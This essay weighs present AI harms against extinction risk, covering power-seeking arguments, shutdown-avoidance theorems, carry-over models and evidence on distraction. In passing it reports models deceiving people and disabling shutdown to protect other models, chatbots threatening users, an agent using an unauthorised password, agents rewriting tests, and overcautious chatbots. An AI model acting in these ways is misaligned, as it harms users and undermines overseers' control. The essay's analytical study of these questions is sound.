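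The objection can also compare people one at a time. The first programme saves 1,000 people from certain death, while the second lowers each person's risk by one in a million. Someone who looks for the strongest individual claim will choose the first, even though the second saves more lives on average. That reasoning works if the 1,000 are known people, such as the patients on a ward. If nobody knows who they will be, the first programme lowers the risk for each of the eight billion by only one in eight million, so the second is better for everyone. Some present harms do have known victims. Transformer's essay mentions content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, and the objection is much stronger in their case.

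### Doubts about the risk itself

The philosopher David Thorstad questions one of the main arguments for thinking the risk is high. He takes it from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who set it out in six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
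4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will continue until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Supporters of this argument often rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as resources and survival. Thorstad thinks they conflate three claims: that power would help agents reach many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The argument needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

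People who defend the strong claim point to systems that have learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

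A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent will do with real tools. In the spring of 2026, Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that the company did not see very significant scheming or collusion in its models, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The same newsletter mentions a study in which Californian researchers reported that seven leading models deceived people and disabled shutdown mechanisms to protect other models. The Hugging Face break-in followed a few months later. None of these systems sought permanent control of humanity, so Thorstad's main point still holds, but a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it.

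Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof that agents will seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state is, roughly, the best total reward the agent could expect to collect after leaving it, averaged over the rewards the agent might care about. Turner and colleagues then ask what happens when they rearrange the same rewards among the states.

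Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it could stay. The three outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best outcome is in the room. The theorem generalises this result to show that, other things being equal, most arrangements of the rewards favour the choice that keeps more options open. Since shutdown leaves an agent with no options, most arrangements favour avoiding it.

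Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking power from humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also objects that the result depends on how the model represents shutdown. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the theorem would imply that most agents prefer to count sheep forever. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, but then the number of states is a bad guide to what the agent will do.

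Finally, we can't tell which rewards training will produce by counting the possible ones. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would help her only by luck.

Other philosophers are less optimistic about what training will produce. In a reply to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about whether alignment can succeed, arguing partly that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. Simon Goldstein also co-wrote the work that Thorstad cites for the claim that language models understand morality well, so he has supplied arguments to both sides.

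Thorstad shows that some leading arguments for the risk are incomplete, not that the risk is small. He thinks political attention and money on the present scale, including more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, need a correspondingly strong argument, whereas Price thinks dismissing the risk needs a strong argument. They can both be right, because a case may be good enough to justify research but too weak to justify a large budget. Suppose Thorstad persuades the foundation in the example to lower its estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. It should then choose the programme that saves 1,000 people, but it would still have good reason to want someone to study the risk.

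### The fear that present concerns crowd out extinction

People who want direct work on catastrophic risk also complain about distraction. In May 2024 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused large technology companies of drawing attention away from existential risk to delay regulation, and compared them to the tobacco industry (Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*). Gebru and her allies accuse AI companies of drawing attention toward existential risk. Both accusations could be true, since a company that wants to avoid a law can point to a problem the law doesn't cover. Tegmark thought governments could deal with both ongoing harms and larger risks.

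The advocacy group ControlAI has refused to soften its message. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that people who advised the group to concentrate on "current issues" were wrong. He reports that it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction and superintelligence. These are the campaign's own figures, and endorsing a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that companies oppose.

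Leicht worries that if the safety movement tried to become popular, it would have to recruit people who care mainly about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies. Those causes are easier to explain, and their supporters can see whether they are winning, whereas nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. He expects such causes to take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy its members with laws that do little about catastrophe. He would prefer groups with a single cause, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for legislation on child sexual abuse material.

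A bill from spring 2026 gives his worry some support. Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Sanders talked about extinction at length when announcing the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer concluded that extinction risk was "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. The bill had almost no chance of passing, so it is evidence of the politicians' priorities but not that anything was lost from the law.

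Later that spring, Transformer's essay on "normies", meaning people outside the safety movement, argued that the movement should stop fearing these allies. The movement had long worried that taking up ordinary concerns would push extinction out of legislation, but the essay said they were the most likely way to get extinction onto the agenda at all. A protest in San Francisco that March against the race to build AI drew a couple of hundred people at most, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes town meetings about data centres that had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised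 groups that turned up would shape the result.

The poll can support either side. People whose cause ranks last have little to lose by joining a coalition, but their cause is also the easiest for the coalition to drop. McCoy and Leicht are partly talking about different stages of lawmaking. Public anger about jobs and electricity prices can get a bill on AI debated. Later bargaining determines whether the bill also requires companies to test for loss of control, and people worried about extinction will have few votes to offer at that stage unless their allies want the same clause.

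## The view that solving present problems prepares for larger ones

Researchers can support the same work for different reasons. One engineer may want an AI agent to stay within its permissions because customers complain when it doesn't, while another hopes the same fix will help people control a much stronger system in ten years. If enough work serves both purposes, effort spent on present alignment problems also helps address the larger risk.

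Carry-over is the share of what people gain from working on one safety problem that still helps with a later, larger one. It ranges from 0, when none of it helps, to 1, when all of it does.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that present work prepares for later dangers may mean that it will be enough, so nobody needs a separate programme on extinction. They may instead mean only that it will help, which leaves room for direct work on extinction as well.

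Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, comes close to the strong claim. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes his 2023 prediction that customers and regulators would press companies hard to get rid of unaligned systems. A firm whose assistant ignores instructions may well lose business, and Dung agrees in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023) that misalignment tends to make a system less useful. But Dung also argues that more capable systems will be harder to align and could do more damage when misaligned. Customers can only complain about faults they notice, and they may enjoy some faults, such as flattery.

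An online commenter who writes as suspected spinozist is optimistic on technical grounds, and can't think of many failures in existing systems that were too hard for engineers to fix. Past failures include Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler in 2025. But the commenter also worries that people have often dismissed alarming behaviour in ways that would be catastrophic with more powerful AI, and so does not make the strong claim. An engineer may also suppress one fault without learning its cause, and a similar fault can then appear elsewhere.

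Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing research on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable. Researchers also disagree about how great the danger is. In an informal 2021 survey mentioned by Transformer, some safety researchers put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5 percent and others put it above 95 percent. Only people near the bottom of that range can comfortably rely on present work alone.

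Kasirzadeh makes the weak claim. She wants policymakers to concentrate on risks they can already measure without ignoring improbable catastrophes. Some people object that present fixes can't scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. She accepts that AI differs fundamentally from aircraft but thinks standards for it could develop in the same way. That depends on there being decades in which to develop them, and on early failures being small enough to learn from.

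Stephen Casper, who denied that existential safety is separate from near-term work, also holds the weak claim. In Noema, Blake Richards and his co-authors oppose treating extinction risk as a separate priority, which in practice comes close to the strong claim.

### Five ways present work could help later

Solving a present problem prepares for larger ones most directly when it produces a technique that engineers can reuse. When a medical chatbot reports 90 percent confidence, it should be right nine times out of ten. If it is right only six times out of ten, a doctor may skip a test that the patient needed. An engineer who corrects this may find a method that later lets an agent running a power grid warn its operators when it is unsure. Critch and Krueger (2020) include calibrated confidence reports among the 29 research directions in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety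 (ARCHES)* that might help humanity survive advanced AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety share concerns about transparency and reproducibility, so some techniques would be useful in both fields. Only experiments can show whether a method still works on a more dangerous system.

Engineers can also get feedback from real failures that they can't get from a thought experiment. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody had intended this. When users publish such a conversation, the developer can look for what set off the threats, change the system and check whether they stop. But Bengio and colleagues don't know whether episodes like this foreshadow behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. If the threats came from a quirk of one product, fixing them taught its developer little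 about later systems.

Researchers may transfer to larger problems more easily than their methods do, because people can retrain. Someone who has spent five years inspecting hiring software would probably learn to inspect AI agents faster than a novice would. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls that ten years earlier the researcher Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, whom many governments want to consult. Its growth shows how fast expertise can develop, but it is weaker evidence that people move from present problems to larger ones, since Dafoe was already defending Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence in 2016. The gap between the two research communities could also keep people and ideas from moving between them. Roytburg and Miller want to narrow it with shared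 research programmes and venues.

Institutions can outlast their first staff and the technology they began with. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses. If a company found that its coding agent had used a password nobody gave it, the company would report this, investigators would classify the cause in terms shared across the industry, and other companies could check their own agents. The same system could later handle reports of more dangerous behaviour. She also proposes "safety science courts", panels from several disciplines that would audit models, try to reproduce companies' claims and publish warnings, much as drug-safety committees do. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the review behind her essay, likewise recommends building AI safety on the wider engineering of safe systems. But institutions can also carry over bad habits. For example, inspectors trained on chatbots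 might pass a dangerous agent because it met every item on the chatbot checklist.

Finally, present work can earn public trust. Societies may never agree on how likely extinction is, but Kasirzadeh points out that they can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. People who see a regulator enforce that rule may be more willing to believe its warnings about dangers they can't see. She argues that tangible short-term benefits can sustain long-term spending on existential risk. False alarms erode trust, and Critch and Krueger worry that too many would make all discussion of existential safety look inflammatory. Clumsy safety work can also erode trust, as Paul Christiano feared overcautious chatbots might.

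### When a solution stops working

In 2020, Critch and Krueger judged AI systems too limited to threaten human survival, but they thought present safety work could still raise or lower the chances of survival. Self-driving cars already put lives at risk, and a way of making them safe might also apply to more powerful AI. But if a technique works on today's systems and fails on stronger ones, people may keep trusting it after it stops protecting them.

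Critch and Krueger give the example of a rule to switch off any machine that malfunctions. The rule works well for simple machines. It fails if a country's food distribution depends on the system, so that no government dares to stop it, or if the system has found ways to prevent people from stopping it. Every successful shutdown before then would have made the rule look more reliable. Critch and Krueger therefore treat predicting which techniques will generalise as a research problem in its own right.

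A solution that works can also create new problems. Suppose researchers learn how to make one AI assistant serve one person faithfully. Companies then release millions of assistants, which bargain and compete with one another on behalf of their owners, before anyone has studied the effects. For this reason, Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. The research will help whoever later studies how many assistants interact, but the product may be released before that study is done. A solution might also make rival developers more willing to release powerful systems, and so speed up a race between them. In such cases, solving a present problem could make the larger ones worse overall.

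Critch and Krueger also expect some present ethical questions to become questions of survival. Unfair or unaccountable software rarely puts anyone in physical danger today, but it might if AI had far more influence over the world, just as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public.

Job loss shows how this could happen. An illustrator who loses her work to an image generator is in no physical danger. But Critch and Krueger imagine companies run entirely by AI that outcompete those run by people, first in finance or manufacturing and later in mining and forestry. If these companies could sustain an economy without human workers or customers, people would have nothing left to bargain with, and the companies' waste or demand for resources could become deadly. Everyone would then depend on rules about who controls automated companies. A remedy for job loss doesn't necessarily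 make extinction less likely. A retraining grant, for example, would help the illustrator without affecting who controls such companies.

### Present harms as risk factors

Some present harms might endanger humanity without any further advance in AI. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the idea of a risk factor from Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it is not such a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is a common example, because it could push the countries towards nuclear or biological weapons.

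Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this spreads misinformation and deepens political division. Elected representatives become less willing to compromise, so they struggle to pass laws on any serious danger, whether from a virus, the climate or AI. In another pandemic, people who distrust their government may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine.

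Rivalry between states could do similar damage. A government that fears falling behind may let its developers cut corners on safety, and they may still be doing so when somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The same rivalry makes nuclear war more likely and diverts money from reducing other dangers. Surveillance could also help a repressive regime last indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

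Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call all this a hypothesis. Their diagram has arrows from present AI to each source of existential risk, but they don't estimate how strong any of the effects are. They tentatively single out rivalry between states for further research because it bears on five of the six sources in the diagram, though they call such deductions speculative at best. They also leave aside most of the ways AI might reduce these risks.

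If this argument is right, people who work on misinformation or surveillance have reason to think they are also protecting humanity's future, even if none of their methods ever applies to a superintelligence. The argument supports some alignment work much less. Training a coding agent not to rewrite its tests does little for public trust in vaccines, so its value against later dangers depends mainly on whether the method still works on later systems.

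### Does early work compound?

The analogy with oil refining depends on compounding, in which earlier safety work makes later safety work more productive. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what must be true for the argument to hold.

Suppose a funder can buy either ten units of present work or ten units of direct work on catastrophic risk. The present work grows by 15 percent a year as methods, staff and institutions improve, while the direct work stays at ten units. After eight years the present work has grown to about 30.6 units, so it matches the direct work if at least 33 percent of it helps with catastrophic risk. After four years it has grown to 17.5 units, and at least 57 percent of it would have to help.

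But direct work may grow as well. If both grow by 15 percent a year, the threshold is 1 at every date, so the present work can match the direct work only if all of it carries over. In general the threshold is

c = [(1 + d) ÷ (1 + p)]ᵗ

where p is the yearly growth of present work, d is the yearly growth of direct work, and t is the number of years before the danger arrives. Compounding alone is therefore no argument for present work, which has to grow faster than direct work to gain any advantage.

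The most plausible reason to expect that solving present problems prepares researchers for larger ones is that present problems provide better feedback. An engineer trying to stop a chatbot from flattering its users can test a dozen fixes in a month and build on the best one, which nobody can do with a safeguard against extinction. However, much of the work aimed directly at extinction risk also gets feedback, since researchers can already check whether today's agents resist being switched off. A small new field may also grow faster than an established one because it still has interested people to recruit.

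Research may not compound at all. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much more detailed model of how donors should spread their spending over time, with about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of his estimates. Existing research might make new research cheaper by attracting talent and breaking large problems into smaller ones. It might also make new research more expensive, because newcomers have more to learn and progress comes to depend on a few hard problems. Cook couldn't tell which effect was larger and assumed that they cancel out. He was more hopeful about influence over AI developers, because people who have earned trust find it easier to earn more. He guessed that doubling this influence would make each further dollar spent on it 1.23 times as effective.

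### How long there is to prepare

Short timelines weaken the case for present work, because the work has less time to grow. If the danger arrives after two years, the threshold in the simple model is 0.76. Cook and Corlouer found a similar effect when they compared spending money now with investing it for later. For a hard alignment problem, they advised donors to spend about 35 percent of their money each year if AGI would probably arrive by 2030, but only about 5 percent if it would probably arrive by 2050. In another model, from the Effective Altruism Forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is also higher when time is short, but it never exceeds 5 percent a year, even on an aggressive timeline.

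More time has a drawback for present work too, because AI may change so much that old methods stop applying. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, 1 to 30 percent of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful. A long wait therefore reduces how much present work needs to carry over, but probably also reduces how much of it does.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that people see distant risks poorly, so a researcher who starts too early may study the wrong danger, choose the wrong method, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought that specific research done then might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Money, skills and political influence hold their value better because people can redirect them when they know more. His argument supports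 present work that trains people or builds institutions much more than it supports fixing one chatbot.

When Ord wrote, expert surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended building up resources over the next decade, then doing more research on specific risks. That decade is now over, so his schedule supports more direct work.

His recent advice is mixed. In Forethought's essay he gave about a one in five chance that AI would transform the world within five years, with 2038 as his median date. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he said AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. But he also expects AI safety to become less neglected, which makes direct work more valuable now than later.

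### When gains fade

Safety work also decays. Experienced staff leave, rules lapse, and a new government may close an inspectorate. Suppose the present work in the model grows by 15 percent each year and then loses 10 percent of the total. Its net growth is only 3.5 percent a year (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). After eight years, ten units have become 13.2 instead of 30.6, and the carry-over threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.76. A yearly loss of about 13 percent cancels the growth. At 15 percent, the ten units shrink to 8.3, and even complete carry-over isn't enough.

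Direct work can also lose value over time. If both kinds of work lose 10 percent of their value a year, the threshold returns to 0.33. Decay therefore weakens the case for present work only if present work loses value faster than direct work. The table shows how much carry-over present work needs to match direct work under several assumptions.

| Assumption | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
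| Present work grows 15% a year, direct work stays constant | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Present work grows 15%, direct work grows 5% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Both grow 15% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present work grows 15% and then loses 10%, direct work stays constant | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Present work grows 15% and then loses 15%, direct work stays constant | 1.10 | 1.20 |

Growth may also level off. Ord expected a movement to grow quickly until it had recruited the people easiest to reach. If the present work grew by 15 percent a year for five years and then stopped growing, it would stay at about 20 units, and the threshold would remain at 0.50 however long people waited.

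Cook and Corlouer guessed that research loses about 3 percent of its value a year, while influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years, partly because the developers who listen may fall behind those who don't. These guesses include the loss of relevance, which the simple model counts separately as carry-over, so they can't go directly into the table. They still suggest that influence fades faster than research, which is awkward because Cook expected influence to compound.

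Growth can also end suddenly. In a model published on 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer assumed that available money was growing by 20 percent a year. They estimated the total wealth behind the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk, at $32.3 billion. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt within three weeks of the model's publication.

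## Evidence on whether extinction risk crowds out other concerns

If attention to extinction risk has taken money, researchers or legislative time away from present problems, the case for shifting effort back is stronger. People have asserted or denied that this has happened far more often than they have tested it. The most careful test so far is about public opinion.

### What alarming headlines do to public concern

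Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Most participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. Some read only about AI as a threat to human survival, some only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

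In February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans to rate how capable AI was of causing various harms. They worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked 3,000 new participants, half of them British, to rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked another 4,800 Americans all three questions.

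The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The P value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and a few might have appeared true by chance.

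| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one result suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. In June, with a larger sample, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. The unadjusted June result gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall in concern is unlikely but a small one is possible. The article's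 title makes a slightly stronger claim than its results support. Hoes and Gilardi describe those results as a lack of consistent evidence for distraction.

Participants were also more worried about present harms to begin with. They thought these harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them, although they expected both to have about the same impact.

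Participants in this survey rated each risk on its own scale, so they could give extinction a higher score without giving bias a lower one. A committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Participants also read five headlines rather than several years of news, and they could state a concern without giving anything up. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

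The public may not dwell on extinction for long. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI, argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. It finds that nearer harms such as job loss do more to raise concern. If so, extinction can't be drawing much public attention away from other concerns. Donors and officials might react differently.

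### The Distraction Argument, step by step

In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues judge these four claims largely unsupported. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper's evidence deserves the same scrutiny as the critics'.

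Their argument that ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply is convincing. Their reply on executives is less convincing. They note that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the risks. This shows that executives can gain influence without talking about extinction, but not whether such talk has given AI executives more influence than they would otherwise have. Unlike the executives in those industries, several AI executives have emphasized the risk.

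Swoboda and colleagues offer two examples concerning companies' public statements. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model were unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. The Google example shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it, but it provides little evidence about what Google's lobbyists discuss with officials. The OpenAI example is also limited, because a company can try to silence employees while talking about distant risks in public.

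Companies' written safety policies give the critics better evidence. Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?* that the frameworks of leading AI developers mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer must add safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability. Most of the frameworks have no such threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. This shows which risks companies chose to include, but not that concern about extinction displaced concern about discrimination. Showing that would require evidence that a company had planned a rule on discrimination and dropped it to make room, or that it would have written one if nobody had talked about extinction.

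The four effects also might not cause distraction, because one concern can gain without another losing. Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of extinction could cause some distraction, even if not much. However, their version of the argument requires all four effects, whereas a critic of such talk needs only one that does serious harm. Their version also leaves out donors and students, whose choices are among the more plausible ways for extinction risk to displace other concerns.

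### What legislatures did

Swoboda and colleagues have better evidence on policy, where fear of extinction did not stop politicians from acting on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

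The laws of 2026 mostly fit the same pattern. California passed laws on auditing AI and banned employers from firing workers solely on an AI system's decision. The European Union's "omnibus" amendments banned AI-generated intimate imagery but delayed duties for high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software. A critic could say the delay hurts people whom such software treats unfairly. But the omnibus was meant to simplify rules for business, so commercial pressure is a more obvious explanation for the delay than fear of extinction.

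None of this evidence shows how many laws on present harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. A parliament that passed three such laws in a year might otherwise have passed five. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual bills and learn why they stalled. Neither Swoboda and colleagues nor Silva identifies a bill on present harms that failed because lawmakers were focused on extinction risk.

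The nearest case is Newsom's veto of the bill on catastrophic risk, but it is an unclear example, and of the reverse effect, present concerns displacing catastrophic ones. He objected that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, but he also feared that it would burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation.

Conferences have less time than parliaments, so the trade-off between topics is clearer in their agendas. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better places to discuss present harms. The summit probably gave less time to those harms than a general meeting on AI would have, but that doesn't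 mean governments gave them less time overall.

### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis for evidence that interest in present harms held up after AI extinction risk became a major news story that spring. The analysis compared the months before and after, using data on new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, and grants to organisations that work on present harms. It also examined whether concern about climate change had distracted environmentalists from air pollution or habitat loss, as a possible parallel, but found no clear answer.

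Most of the indicators rose. Prominent critics of the industry, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its previous grant, in 2021. Gebru's institute, DAIR, also received more per year than before. However, foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the decisions may have been under way before the news coverage began.

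The rise in searches for both extinction risk and other AI concerns doesn't settle whether one crowds out the other, because ChatGPT had made people more curious about almost everything to do with AI, which could have hidden a loss of interest in the other concerns. The analysis used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. For most topics, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. It was associated with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, but with fewer for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics.

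Yet searches for copyright and AI ethics both rose strongly over the period. If the model is right, they would have risen even more without the talk of extinction. The model is too weak to establish this, because it assumes that no other event affected searches for both extinction and the topic in question, and because many people look up copyright for reasons unrelated to AI. But it shows how talk of extinction could draw attention away from other topics even while searches for every topic are rising.

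### Can one worry help another?

Some people who fear extinction go further and argue that more concern about one AI risk usually increases concern about the others. They reason that someone who learns a new reason to fear a technology rarely decides that its other dangers are smaller. The February experiment fits this argument, since headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause present harms. The June experiment found a smaller rise that could have been due to chance.

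Supporters of the argument accept that a fixed budget forces a choice, but they think such conflicts are the exception. Some also complain that concerns can harm each other by association, even without competing for money or time. In their view, officials in the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because they connected it with AI ethics, which made them less willing to hear about extinction.

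Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics who questioned in 2023 whether avoiding extinction was urgent, has since said that he was wrong about distraction. He no longer thinks it has occurred, either in the opinions of individuals or in the work of coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, despite being generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is some evidence against the distraction claim because he was one of the critics, but it is still a judgement about a few political episodes.

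### What researchers publish

Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of each year's papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, while their share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent.

Silva believes that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics with the help of money and political influence. These totals don't show ethics research shrinking. The conferences nearly tripled in size and the number of ethics papers kept pace, so safety's share grew because the share of papers on neither subject fell. Critics can point out that ethics' share had fallen to 4.2 percent at the seven general technical conferences by 2025, and that ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety.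 Silva did not test what caused either trend.

Few of the safety papers deal directly with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about biological weapons, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or keeping control of AI systems that resist it. Almost three-quarters of all the safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Most of the growth has therefore been in research that can be done on current models.

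That makes it hard to say how much research goes to present alignment problems. Under Silva's categories, a paper on a model's internals counts as interpretability whether it is meant to stop flattery or to prepare for superintelligence. No good data series separates alignment research on present failures from research on extinction.

The count is also some evidence against the idea that the two concerns help each other. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black communities. The number of papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69 a year, but only about as fast as ethics research as a whole. Some of the gap follows from Silva's definitions, which place most work on social bias under ethics. Still, the rapid growth of safety research brought little visible attention to racial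 harm.

How the two fields compare in size depends heavily on such definitions, and the choice of definition can make one look much larger than the other. Over the six years, Silva counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition of safety and a somewhat different set of conferences, found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics.

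Research inside companies may have shifted more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. This looks more like displacement than the conference totals do. But alignment also makes products easier to sell, so the companies might have moved in this direction even if none of their staff feared extinction.

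### Money and staff

Spending on AI safety is rising quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many of these figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another.

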